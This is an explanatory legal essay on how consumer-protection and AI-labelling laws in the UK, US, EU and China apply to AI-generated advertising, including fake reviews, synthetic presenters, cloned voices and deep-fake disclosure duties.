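In 2026 the ASA investigated two advertisements for Maxxing, an app that uses AI to scan users' faces and recommend ways to look more attractive. One showed a girl with a score of 5.4 out of ten, then an "after" picture with a score of 9.8. In its ruling on both advertisements, *Glow Up LLC*, the ASA found that viewers would take the pictures as factual claims about what the app could do, even though the models seemed to be different people. The company didn't reply to the ASA's enquiries, and the ASA ruled the pictures misleading because it had no evidence that they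 were genuine or typical. It also found the advertisements irresponsible because they exploited young people's insecurities about their looks.

The ASA established that the app used AI, but not whether AI had made the pictures of the models. The ruling still covers the face-cream close-up, because a before-and-after picture needs proof however it was made. The ASA had found the advertisements with its monitoring system, which uses AI to search for likely breaches, so it didn't have to wait for a complaint.

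In another ruling, on a seller called Henry's Boots, the ASA saw no evidence that anyone called Henry made the boots by hand or that the business was closing down. Osborne Clarke treats the case as a sign that the ASA is paying attention to AI in advertising, but the breaches were ordinary. In all three cases the advertiser lost because it couldn't prove what its advertisement implied.

### Fake reviews

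The five-star review below the face-cream video is the easiest part of the advertisement to condemn. The EU's deep-fake rules don't cover it, but consumer law in all three places is strict about such reviews.

In the United States, the main instrument is the FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials (the Consumer Review Rule). The FTC finalised it in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). Fake reviews were already deceptive under Section 5, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone. When a company breaches the rule, the FTC can go straight to federal court and seek civil penalties, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains.

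Under the rule, a review or testimonial is fake if it materially misrepresents any of these points:

- that the reviewer exists;
- that the reviewer used the product or otherwise had experience of it;
- what that experience was.

The FTC's Consumer Review Rule bans businesses from writing, creating or selling fake reviews. It also bans them from buying fake reviews or spreading fake testimonials if they knew or should have known that the content was false. Businesses may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hide the fact that a reviewer works for the company, or suppress bad reviews. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* also lists company-run review sites that pose as independent, and fake followers or views, among the banned practices.

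The FTC's rule on fake reviews has no separate test for AI. When the FTC announced the rule, it gave AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by people who don't exist, though a review that an employee invents is equally fake. But a customer who liked a product and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in her review hasn't misrepresented anything.

The difficult cases fall in between. Suppose the company emails buyers a button that turns a star rating into a paragraph. The buyer is real and has used the cream, but the software may add that her skin felt smoother within a week, which she never noticed. The review would then misrepresent her experience, even though she clicked "post". The FTC's case against the software firm Rytr raised the separate question of whether the maker of review-writing software is also liable.

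The agency's text model invented the buyer whose review appears under the face-cream video, so the review fails at the first point. Strictly, it is a testimonial, because the company put it in an advertisement and not on a page that collects reviews, but the same ban covers both. Venable also warns that the FTC will hold companies liable for fake reviews by third parties acting for them, whatever their contracts say, so hiring an agency wouldn't protect the face-cream company.

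#### The warning letters and the penalty

On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent letters warning ten companies, which it did not name, that they might have broken the rule. It relied on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves, according to the lawyer Jehan Patterson. Some recipients may have paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, or asked for reviews from people who had never tried the product. Both examples involve reviews by people rather than software. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the law, but each company had five business days to send the FTC a plan for complying.

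The letters also make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know the rule prohibited what it was doing. A court can impose civil penalties only if the company knew this or the circumstances imply that it did.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a hundred fake reviews could cost a company up to $5.3 million if each counts separately. Courts rarely need to impose that much, since they must consider how culpable the company was and what it can afford to pay. Venable expected the maximum to rise with inflation in 2026, but the FTC was still using $53,088 that April.

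#### What the FTC has collected

The FTC's most relevant case, announced in April 2026, concerns TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. The FTC says that company employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on TruHeight's website as customers' own, and that the company gave customers free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews. In advice to businesses, the FTC said TruHeight's scientific evidence was a single study of 32 people, which found no meaningful difference between those who took the product and those who didn't.

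The FTC alleged that TruHeight also used AI, buying more than 150 fake social media profiles that relied on chatbots such as ChatGPT to write comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages, according to Truth in Advertising, a US consumer group. The complaint quotes an email in which a co-founder worried that "the bots are not sounding or looking like real people". This suggests that the fakes were not very convincing, but better models have since largely solved that problem. The case is about the closest thing to an AI-written testimonial in the public record.

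TruHeight agreed to a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two owners can't afford the full amount, so the FTC suspends the rest once they have paid $750,000. Ferguson's statement describes the money as consumer redress, so it is not a civil penalty. The dates may also have limited the case, because the rule doesn't apply to conduct before 21 October 2024, and most of the years of fake reviews came before then. The FTC alleged that the employees' reviews stayed on the website until at least November 2024.

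By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, a company that sold business opportunities (DLA Piper, 2025). The company settled for $48.6 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Advertising Law Compliance in 2026* (2026). The settlement covered many allegations, including false claims about what the company's AI software could do, so the sum is a poor guide to the penalty for a fake review.

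In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it misled shoppers about delivery times, suppliers and the authenticity of its reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that this money will also go to consumers. Shein admitted no liability, and the allegations didn't concern AI.

On 11 May 2026, however, the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service after a notification from the FTC, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. The complaint sought civil penalties for breaches of the rule (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*). In October the FTC (2026) announced another suit alleging fake reviews, against a scheme that impersonated the government.

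Redress and penalties affect a company's decision to invent reviews differently. Redress returns money to customers, but a company that can't pay may not return all of it. A penalty can exceed what the fake reviews earned, which gives the company a reason not to write them.

#### Europe and Britain

EU law treats fake reviews even more simply. Since May 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has listed them among practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Traders may not submit or commission false consumer reviews, or say that reviews come from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check. An authority that proves one of these practices doesn't have to show that it affected anyone's decision. The UK's 2024 Act has a similar list and defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. The face-cream review would be unlawful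 under both laws, whether a person or a text model wrote it.

### Endorsers who cannot have used the product

The presenter poses a harder problem than the review because the company can lawfully put her on the screen, as long as she states only facts about the cream that the company can prove. If she says that the cream softened the lines around her eyes, she claims both that it softens lines and that it did so for her. Evidence might support the first claim, but none could support the second.

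In the United States, the FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how Section 5 applies to endorsements. The FTC last updated them in July 2023, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman. Unlike the Consumer Review Rule, the Guides are not binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and if an advertisement represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must use it. The 2023 version defines an endorser as a person, group or institution, or what appears to be one. An invented person can therefore be an endorser if viewers take them for real.

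The National Advertising Division, the US self-regulatory body, reached the same conclusion in 2026. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), one of the division's vice presidents says that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product". The article appeared after *The New York Times* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers recommending supplements to Americans.

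#### When fiction is acceptable

Advertisers can object that this argument would also rule out ordinary commercials, which have long included invented users. The Guides give the example of two shoppers in a supermarket, one of whom tells the other how clean a detergent gets her family's clothes. The FTC regards the conversation as obviously fictional, so it isn't an endorsement, and the advertiser doesn't have to check whether the actress uses the detergent. The FTC also accepts that an announcer can praise a medicine on the company's behalf without claiming any experience of it.

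These examples are acceptable because viewers recognise that the scenes are staged. Viewers cannot tell this from a video of a woman talking into her phone in her bedroom, since real customers make videos that look exactly like hers. The format matters more than the technology, so an AI-generated version of the supermarket scene would be acceptable, but a selfie video in which a human actress posed as an ordinary customer would not.

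A label might not make the selfie video recognisable as fiction. The ASA thinks disclosing that an influencer is AI-generated could sometimes correct a misleading impression. But viewers who see "AI-generated person" may still think the agency used AI to illustrate a real customer's story, when nobody had the experience. Under the Consumer Review Rule, a label might stop the company from misrepresenting that the presenter exists, but the company could still be misrepresenting an experience.

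The company would do better to have the presenter describe test results without talking about herself, or to use a real customer's words. The Guides allow a stand-in as long as the advertisement clearly discloses that the person on screen is not the customer. For a customer's testimonial, the company would still need a genuine customer, her honest words and evidence that her results are typical, so AI would save it little more than the cost of filming.

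The dermatologist's voice raises a similar problem. Under the Guides, an expert must have the expertise that the advertisement implies and must have used it to evaluate the product. The real dermatologist is qualified but never examined the cream, and an invented doctor has no qualifications. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* similarly advises that an AI-made celebrity endorsement probably breaks the British code if it looks real enough to mislead consumers.

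The rules also apply when an advertisement's presenter is AI-generated. Tupikova (2026), in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*, describes an advertisement for the betting company Midnite. British gambling advertisements may not give a prominent role to anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25. The marketing partner that made the video argued that its AI-generated man had no age because he was not real. The ASA banned the advertisement because of how young he looked.

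#### The wellness apps

In October, Harrison Dupré reported on TikTok posts in which AI-generated women cry over their weight-loss injections. These posts test how far the rules reach. They resemble customers' testimonials, with first-person captions and pictures that look like selfies. The daughter's message also reports a result, saying that her mother has seemed much less tired lately. Harrison Dupré found the same style of marketing for AI companions and other wellness services.

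To bring a case, the FTC would first have to connect the posts to the company that benefits, since an account name like WellWithHer doesn't show who runs it. The company could then argue that nobody was fooled because the women are, as Harrison Dupré puts it, "obviously" AI-generated. But that is a journalist's judgment, and someone scrolling quickly past a crying woman may not share it. Image generators are also improving, so this defence will get weaker.

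The company's best argument would be that any deception was not material, since the posts say almost nothing about what the app does and the mother's extra energy comes from the drug. But an app that reminds people to take an injection has few other ways to stand out, and the posts suggest that women who use it feel less ashamed and closer to their families. A viewer who wants that may well download the app because she believes it happened to a real person.

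In 2025 the FTC accused the telehealth firm NextMed of using fake testimonials, manipulated reviews and unsupported weight-loss claims to sell programmes based on the same class of drugs, according to ArentFox Schiff. If the crying women count as testimonials, the Consumer Review Rule would also apply to the company behind the posts, which could owe a penalty for each post.

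## The European Union's duty to label deep fakes in advertising

Consumer law lets the face-cream company use an invented presenter as long as she says only what the company can prove. Since 2 August 2026, however, its agency has also had to tell EU viewers that she is artificial. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deep fake picture, video or sound recording must disclose that AI made or altered it. The Act has no materiality test, so this duty applies even if knowing that the presenter is artificial would not change what anyone buys.

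Under Article 50(5), the disclosure must be "clear and distinguishable" and must reach people no later than when they first see or hear the content. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that people must be able to notice a label, understand it and tell it apart from its surroundings. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice several menus deep doesn't count. First exposure happens separately for each viewer, and many people will scroll onto the face-cream video halfway through. A label in the opening seconds therefore isn't enough, and the agency should repeat it later where possible.

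The duty also applies to agencies outside the EU. A New York agency has to label a deep fake it makes for a campaign in Spain, but not one that reaches Spain only through channels the agency could neither foresee nor control.

Most of this detail comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began, because translating them would take longer than that. By 5 November, the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) were online in 23 languages, where the Commission describes them as adopted and announces no change to the July text.

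### The four criteria

The European Commission divides the Act's definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them to count as a deep fake.

A deep fake must resemble its subject. The AI Act's preamble asks for an "appreciable" resemblance, which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity. The advertising agency compares the content with the subject and looks for the features that make the subject recognisable. The copy can be imperfect, so a voice clone that captures a dermatologist's accent and pace counts even if the dermatologist's family would hear the difference. An invented presenter has no original, so the test is whether she looks and sounds human.

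The subject of a deep fake must be "existing", which is the most disputed word in the definition because an AI-generated presenter doesn't exist in the ordinary sense. The Commission interprets the word in light of the duty's purpose, which is to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud. A realistic invented person can deceive viewers about as well as a copy of a real one, so the subject qualifies if it exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. The consultation draft didn't include the word "plausibly", according to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Dragons, elephants driving cars and people who fly without machines fall outside the definition, provided that they can't mislead anyone.

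The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event, which covers almost anything an advertisement might show. "Persons" covers voices, mannerisms and performances as well as faces, and "objects" covers consumer goods. "Entities" means animals and other living things, so realistic AI-generated puppies like those WiggyDog may have used would qualify. An event can be an ordinary service, such as a spa treatment that never took place.

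Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. For the Commission, authenticity concerns where something came from, for example whether a real woman spoke these words, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. An AI-generated presenter who recites accurate facts about the cream is truthful but not authentic, which is enough to meet this condition. Audience expectations also matter. Cinema audiences don't expect every landscape to be real, so AI-generated backgrounds and special effects in ordinary film production usually fall outside the definition, though AI-generated actors usually don't.

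The definition depends on how content would appear to a viewer, not on what the agency intended. A viewer who takes the presenter for a real woman is equally mistaken whether the agency meant to fool people or only to save the cost of a shoot. An authority can also check how a video appears by watching it, but would struggle to prove the agency's intent. Conversely, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026), a cartoonish alien or a robotic voice is not a deep fake even if the advertiser hoped to deceive people.

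The test can be stricter for some audiences. If children or older people are likely to see the content, appearing authentic to them may be enough to meet the test. The Commission lets an agency assume a narrower audience for content shown only to subscribers or in a company newsletter, but a paid advertisement on an open social network is not limited to such an audience.

### The Commission's advertising examples

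The arguing mice in the European Commission's hypothetical cheese advertisement can't be a deep fake, but other parts of the video may still need a label. If the advertising agency also generated a cheese that looks riper and creamier than the one in the shops, that cheese could mislead people.

A real car in front of an AI-generated background isn't a deep fake either, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car or its use. For example, the background can be a coast road, but a boulder field under a small family car would suggest that the car can cross it.

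An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is, in a way that could mislead, needs a label. Consumer law generally forbids such a picture even with a label, so for product pictures the labelling duty mostly adds a second breach for advertisers who are already breaking the law, and requires little of honest ones. A company probably doesn't need to label an accurate AI-generated picture of its own product, though this isn't certain, because viewers may still assume that it is a photograph.

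Small edits to real material seldom create a deep fake. The Commission mentions colour correction, lighting changes, removing passers-by and replacing a background for purely aesthetic reasons. It warns that whether any of these edits creates a deep fake depends on its effect on viewers.

### The face-cream advertisement under the test

The presenter needs a label even if her script is harmless. She looks like a real human being, so the agency can only dispute whether she falsely appears authentic. It could argue that everyone expects actors in commercials and nobody takes them for genuine customers, and the Commission accepts that people sometimes expect nothing authentic. But viewers who expect an actress still expect a human one, and the Commission considers fully AI-generated actors likely to mislead even when it discusses films. Many of the viewers are also probably older, because the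 platform chose people who had been reading about wrinkles.

The dermatologist's cloned voice also needs a label, even if the doctor consented to its use. The law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) points out that permission and cleared rights don't affect whether content is a deep fake. Gleiss Lutz thinks even an anonymous synthetic voice could count if it sounds real.

The close-up needs a label because softening wrinkles in an advertisement for wrinkle cream changes what viewers believe about the product. The agency has a slightly better argument here, since the Commission lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the edits that may be insignificant, and softening a few lines sounds like one of them. If the agency instead used AI to show the average result of a sound study, the letters "AI" might satisfy the Act but not consumer law.

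The results differ noticeably from those under the American trade body's framework.

| Content | EU AI Act, on the Commission's reading | IAB framework |
|---|---|---|
| Invented presenter in the leading role | Label | Label |
| Real doctor's voice, cloned with consent for an ordinary endorsement | Label | No label |
| Generic synthetic voice-over | Possibly a label, if it sounds like a real person | No label |
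| Real product against an AI-generated background | No label, unless it misleads about the product | No label |
| Hotel film from which AI has removed the tourists | Label if the empty beach would mislead guests | No label |

### When an advertisement is a creative work

The Act has a lighter rule for deep fakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. Their makers must still disclose the deep fake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission interprets the exception strictly. It asks whether the work uses a style typical of such works, whether it appears where people would look for them, and whether the audience expects them. Content doesn't qualify if its nature might confuse people, or if it is purely commercial or purely informative and recognisable as such.

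Two of the Commission's examples of what doesn't qualify resemble the face-cream video. One is a teleshopping-style film in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it. In the other, a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, and the video shows only what the product does.

Some advertisements may qualify for the lighter rule for evidently creative works, and the Commission leaves this to case-by-case judgment. A perfume company's short film about a ball in eighteenth-century Venice, with AI-generated dancers and no claim about the perfume except its name, would evidently be fiction. If a dancer said that the scent lasts twelve hours, the film would become partly informative, and the ordinary labelling rule would apply, as it does to any deep fake that is both creative and informative.

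Lawyers and industry bodies disagree about how much room this leaves for advertising. Reed Smith considers advertising unlikely ever to qualify. Davis+Gilbert's *EU AI Act Guidance Expands AI Disclosure Rules for Advertisers* (2026) comes to nearly the same conclusion, arguing that the commercial side of a mixed work generally prevails, although the July text gives that priority to the informative side. FESI, the European sporting goods federation, is more hopeful about fictional worlds and stylised stories, in comments that the European Outdoor Group published. The July wording supports FESI, at least for advertisements like the perfume film.

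The benefit would be small in any case. Reed Smith suggests that creative works could carry a notice at the start, information alongside the work or a line in the end credits. Few people watch a twenty-second advertisement to the end, so only a notice at the start is likely to reach most viewers, and that isn't very different from an ordinary label.

### Advertising copy on health, safety and the environment

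The definition of a deep fake leaves out text, but Article 50(4) has a second rule for text. A company must disclose that AI wrote or altered a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission says these matters include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety, environmental protection and anything else that people may reasonably debate.

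Ordinary AI-written marketing copy is exempt from labelling. A slogan conveys no real information, and the Commission's list of exempt texts includes advertisements and product descriptions. But the exemption covers only copy that makes no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Gleiss Lutz's examples of copy that may need a disclosure are health claims for a food supplement, safety promises for an insurance policy and sustainability claims for a consumer product. A company blog may need one too, since the Commission's examples of text that needs a label include a lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease.

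For the face cream, "softens the look of fine lines" is probably a cosmetic claim and not a matter of public health, whereas "safe during pregnancy" concerns health and "kinder to the oceans" concerns the environment. This rule doesn't cover the generated five-star review, because the review doesn't inform people about a public matter.

Companies can avoid the disclosure if a person checks the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission explains that the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including whether the facts are right. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. Whoever takes editorial responsibility must also make their contact details easy to find. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the check.

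An agency can meet these conditions for a dozen product pages, but it will struggle if software writes a new version of a health claim for every visitor, since nobody reads each version before it appears. The Commission doesn't count a chatbot's news summary as "published" if only the user who requested it can see it. An agency might argue that the same applies to a health claim shown to one person, but visitors to a shop haven't requested the text, and together they are a large public.

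Pictures and videos have no equivalent exception. The face-cream video would still need a label for its presenter even if a dermatologist had checked every frame. This difference makes sense if the two rules address different worries, since a careful reader can correct errors in a text, but checking the video would not make its presenter a real woman.

### What the label looks like

The Act doesn't prescribe wording for the label. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up, gives guidance on labels in one part and covers the machine-readable marks that AI providers must add to their output in the other.

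Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* (2026) explains how the Code applies to marketing. A visible label must contain the letters "AI", and signatories are encouraged to state whether AI generated or modified the content. The label should sit inside the picture or video where practicable, stay visible long enough to be noticed, keep clear of other overlays and stand out against any background. In a video, it should appear at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption. In a text, it should appear at the top or near the headline. A radio or podcast advertisement needs a short spoken notice at the beginning, in English or the language of the advertisement.

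Signatories to the Code may design their own label or use one of three EU icons: a basic icon, one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified (PPC Land, *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, 2026). In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when it came with text, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The sparkle icon that American advertisers may now use wouldn't meet the Code on its own, because it doesn't contain the letters "AI".

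The face-cream video mixes a generated woman with a modified photograph, so neither of the specific icons fits all of it. The agency would do better to put the basic icon beside the words "AI-generated person" while the presenter is on screen and "AI-modified image" over the close-up. It should also check the video on a phone, where the platform's buttons and caption may cover the label. The Commission expects agencies to take reasonable steps to keep labels intact during distribution, for example through contracts with the firms that show the advertisement. On very large platforms, an agency can use the platform's labelling tool if the result is clear, but the agency remains responsible.

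Around 190 organisations had signed the Code by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). They include companies that make AI tools, so it is unclear from the total how many advertisers or agencies have signed. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories do what they promised, and may reduce fines for those that did. Organisations that haven't signed must show by their own means that they comply, and the Commission recommends that they compare their practices with the Code point by point. Bird & Bird expects authorities to interpret the Act through the Code whether or not a company has signed. Reed Smith warns that signing and then falling short is worse than not signing, so a small agency could reasonably follow the Code without signing it.

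### Objections to the broad definition

The European Advertising Standards Alliance, which represents advertising self-regulation in Europe, objects that the guidelines extend the concept of a deep fake "beyond the wording of the AI Act", as Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026) reports. The objection has merit, because the lawmakers wrote "existing persons" and the Commission includes people who never existed. One reply is that an invented woman does resemble existing persons, because she looks like women in general, though not like any particular woman. Another is that a narrow reading would let advertisers escape the duty by altering a real face slightly until it matched nobody. Both replies are reasonable, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If it sided with the advertisers, the face-cream presenter would no longer need a label under Article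 50(4), although the dermatologist's voice still would.

Another complaint is about the term "deep fake" itself, which most people associate with fraud. A company that licenses a voice and pays its owner may resent having its work put in the same category. Reed Smith says that synthetic voice firms may not think of their products as deep fakes. This is mostly a problem of vocabulary, because the label never has to include the words "deep fake". But a marketing department that searches its work for deep fakes in the everyday sense will overlook most of what the Act covers.

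Advertisers also warned the Commission that too many labels would teach people to ignore them. The Commission shares this worry and made some concessions. Startmag's *AI, here is how the EU watered down the rules on labels*, drawing on reporting by the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the final text exempts whole background replacements for aesthetic purposes, whereas the draft exempted only extensions and changes to details. The final text also loosens the rules on repeating labels during a broadcast. Startmag presents these changes as a victory for the advertising industry. The background exemption seems sound to the extent that it keeps labels for things that matter, but the looser rule on repetition is harder to defend because people who start watching late are the most likely to miss the label.

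FESI complains that the treatment of marketing is still uncertain and that the Commission didn't provide the sector-specific guidance FESI had asked for. Much does depend on judgment, including whether a background is purely aesthetic and whether an advertisement is evidently fiction. An agency in doubt can always add a label, but it may lose sales if labels put customers off, as many advertisers believe. Labeling everything also adds to the fatigue the Commission wants to avoid. Decisions by authorities and courts would reduce the uncertainty more than another set of hypothetical examples.

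### Enforcement since August

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules, enforce most of the duty, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Not every country was ready when the duty began. Gleiss Lutz reported after 2 August that Germany's enforcement law was still going through the legislative process, although the government had adopted its draft in February.

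Reed Smith found that scrutiny of AI-made content at that point came mainly from consumer protection and data protection authorities. A consumer authority can treat a missing label as a misleading omission if it shows that the label could have affected a purchase. According to Gleiss Lutz, competitors and consumer groups may also go to court to stop an unlabelled advertisement. A rival skincare brand that films real customers, for example, would have reason to sue.

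The Commission doesn't require labels on deep fakes that a company generated before 2 August 2026, so if the agency made the face-cream video in July, the video could still run without a label in December. An authority would need the agency's or the AI tool's records to check when it was made. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date counts instead, so a health article that AI wrote in July needs a disclosure if the company first published it in September without a human check.

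## Labelling laws in the United States, China and India

Outside the EU, the labelling rules for the face-cream presenter depend on where viewers see her. New York and California require a label because she is an invented person in an advertisement. Pennsylvania will require one only if the use of AI misleads consumers about the product. The Chinese and Indian rules cover all kinds of AI-made content, not only advertising, and place most of the duties on the companies that run AI tools and online platforms.

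### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Senate Bill 8420-A on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), it is the first state law aimed at digitally created human performers in commercial advertising. The duty to disclose depends on whether such a performer appears, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone.

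The legislature added the duty to a section of the General Business Law that dates from 1965. The older part requires dealers who advertise goods to make clear that they are dealers, so that a business can't pose as a private seller. The new duty fits there quite well because it is meant to keep advertisers from passing off software as a person.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm", that is intended to give the impression of a human performer who isn't recognisable as any real one. The words "software algorithm" also cover older computer graphics, which the American trade body's framework leaves out. The definition depends on what the maker intended, whereas the EU test depends on how the content appears to viewers. This difference hardly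 matters for the face cream, because the agency chose a lifelike woman on purpose.

The performance must be visual or audiovisual. The law exempts audio advertisements, so an AI-generated voice in a radio commercial needs no label. The definition does not cover digital replicas of recognisable people, and New York has a separate law on replicas of dead performers.

A business that produces an advertisement for a product or service it sells must "conspicuously disclose" that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. The law doesn't define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording. An agency could reasonably use the FTC's standard, under which a clear disclosure is difficult to miss and easy to understand. Showing the words "AI-generated person" for as long as the performer is on screen would probably be enough, but a line in the caption that viewers must tap to expand probably wouldn't.

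The duty applies only if the business has "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic. This protects a shop that buys a finished video in good faith. Read literally, the wording also protects a company that never asks its agency how it made the presenter. As AI-generated people become harder to recognise, more companies will be able to say truthfully that they didn't know.

It is also unclear whether the agency has a duty of its own, because the law covers businesses that deal in the property or service they advertise, and the agency doesn't sell the face cream. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* describes several provisions as open to interpretation.

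Advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech into another language are also exempt. The law doesn't apply to the media that carry an advertisement. Fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

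### California

California's Senate Bill 1050 became law on 16 September 2026. The text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, gives no start date, so the duty begins on 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule.

Unlike New York's, California's definition of a synthetic performer includes voices and excludes figures made without any generative AI, such as those made with older computer graphics. A synthetic voice that reads an entire podcast advertisement will therefore need a disclosure in California, although it needs none in New York or under the trade body's framework.

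The advertisement must include the performer "prominently", which means that the performer does at least one of these things:

- demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground;
- speaks the narration or the commercial message, on or off camera;
- illustrates or reacts to the narration or message.

The face-cream presenter easily qualifies, but a generated passer-by in the background doesn't. New York's law has no such limit, so the same passer-by seems to need a label there. The California law may also not cover some still pictures. It applies to advertisements published in an "advertising medium", which it defines as a business that distributes audio or audiovisual advertisements. A generated model in a printed magazine therefore seems to fall outside it, while New York's law covers any medium.

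California's law is also more precise about the label. The label must be difficult to miss and easy to understand, and a reasonable consumer must be able to notice, read and understand it as presented. Its wording must be close to one of two models in the law, "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The sparkle icon that the American trade body now accepts has no words, so it can't meet the wording requirement, and the EU's basic icon probably can't either. An agency that wants one label for the EU, New York and California could write "AI-generated: features a synthetic performer".

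California's exemptions resemble New York's but add one for AI that only provides accessibility features. Unlike in New York, the duty doesn't depend on knowledge. It falls on a person who creates an advertisement *and* causes its publication. If the agency creates the video and the cosmetics company pays to run it, each could claim to have done only one of these. A court would probably still hold at least one of them responsible, since the company can be said to have created the advertisement through its agency. Media companies have to act only after a court order.

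### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act, Senate Bill 806, on 7 October 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro signed it on 22 October, and it takes effect on 21 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*). The law covers images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly modified, whether or not they show a person. It exempts text-only advertisements, parody, satire, commentary and clearly fictional content.

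An advertiser must add a label only if it knowingly, recklessly or wilfully uses AI-generated or AI-modified content in a way that misleads consumers about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what it is selling. The label must state that the advertisement "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence", appear when consumers first see the content and, where technically feasible, be permanent or very hard to remove. Courts can impose a fine of up to $3,000.

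Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) describes two ways to read the word "false" in the law. On the broad reading, an AI-generated picture of a product creates a false perception because consumers think they are looking at a photograph of the real thing. On the narrow reading, the picture must also misrepresent the product, so the law mostly requires labels on advertisements that are already illegal under Pennsylvania's false advertising law and the FTC Act. A label wouldn't make those advertisements legal, and the new law preserves all other remedies.

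The politicians who made the law disagree about its meaning. Its sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, gave the example of an AI-generated image that leads consumers to believe they are seeing an actual product, which suggests the broad reading. A co-sponsor described the target as AI content that makes a product look better than it is. Another senator complained that the text doesn't specify what the advertisement must be false in comparison with, but neither chamber changed the wording. Shapiro went furthest, announcing on Facebook that any advertisement using AI must make this "crystal clear", according to WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at 'AI slop' in advertisements. Here's what that means* (2026), but the law's text doesn't support that claim.

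WHYY reports that customers have accused several Philadelphia restaurants of advertising with AI-generated pictures of food. If a restaurant generates a picture of a sandwich that looks just like the one it serves, the picture needs a label only under the broad reading. If the picture shows twice as much filling as the real sandwich has, it needs a label under either reading and is illegal even with one.

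The broad reading fits the word "authenticity" better, and the law would have little effect under the narrow one. The narrow reading has the advantage of giving "false" a meaning beyond the mere use of AI. Until a court decides, a restaurant owner would be wise to use the label or, more simply, a real photograph.

The law probably doesn't cover the face-cream presenter on either reading, because viewers' false belief is about her, not the cream. That changes if she says the cream softened her wrinkles. The law clearly covers the altered close-up.

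### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures require both a visible and a hidden label. The visible label consists of words, sounds or graphics that people can plainly perceive. The hidden label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-made and gives the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

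The provider of the AI service adds both labels. For a generated video, the visible label must appear on the opening frame and near the player, and the provider may repeat it in the middle or at the end. A mandatory national standard adds technical details. For example, the height of the lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, and the label on a video's opening frame must last at least two seconds.

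China requires visible labels for services that could confuse the public, a category already defined in its 2023 rules on synthetic media. It includes tools that generate or swap faces, imitate voices, or write text as a person would. Every artificial part of the face-cream advertisement therefore probably needs a visible label, including the five-star review, which the EU's deep-fake rules and all three American laws do not cover.

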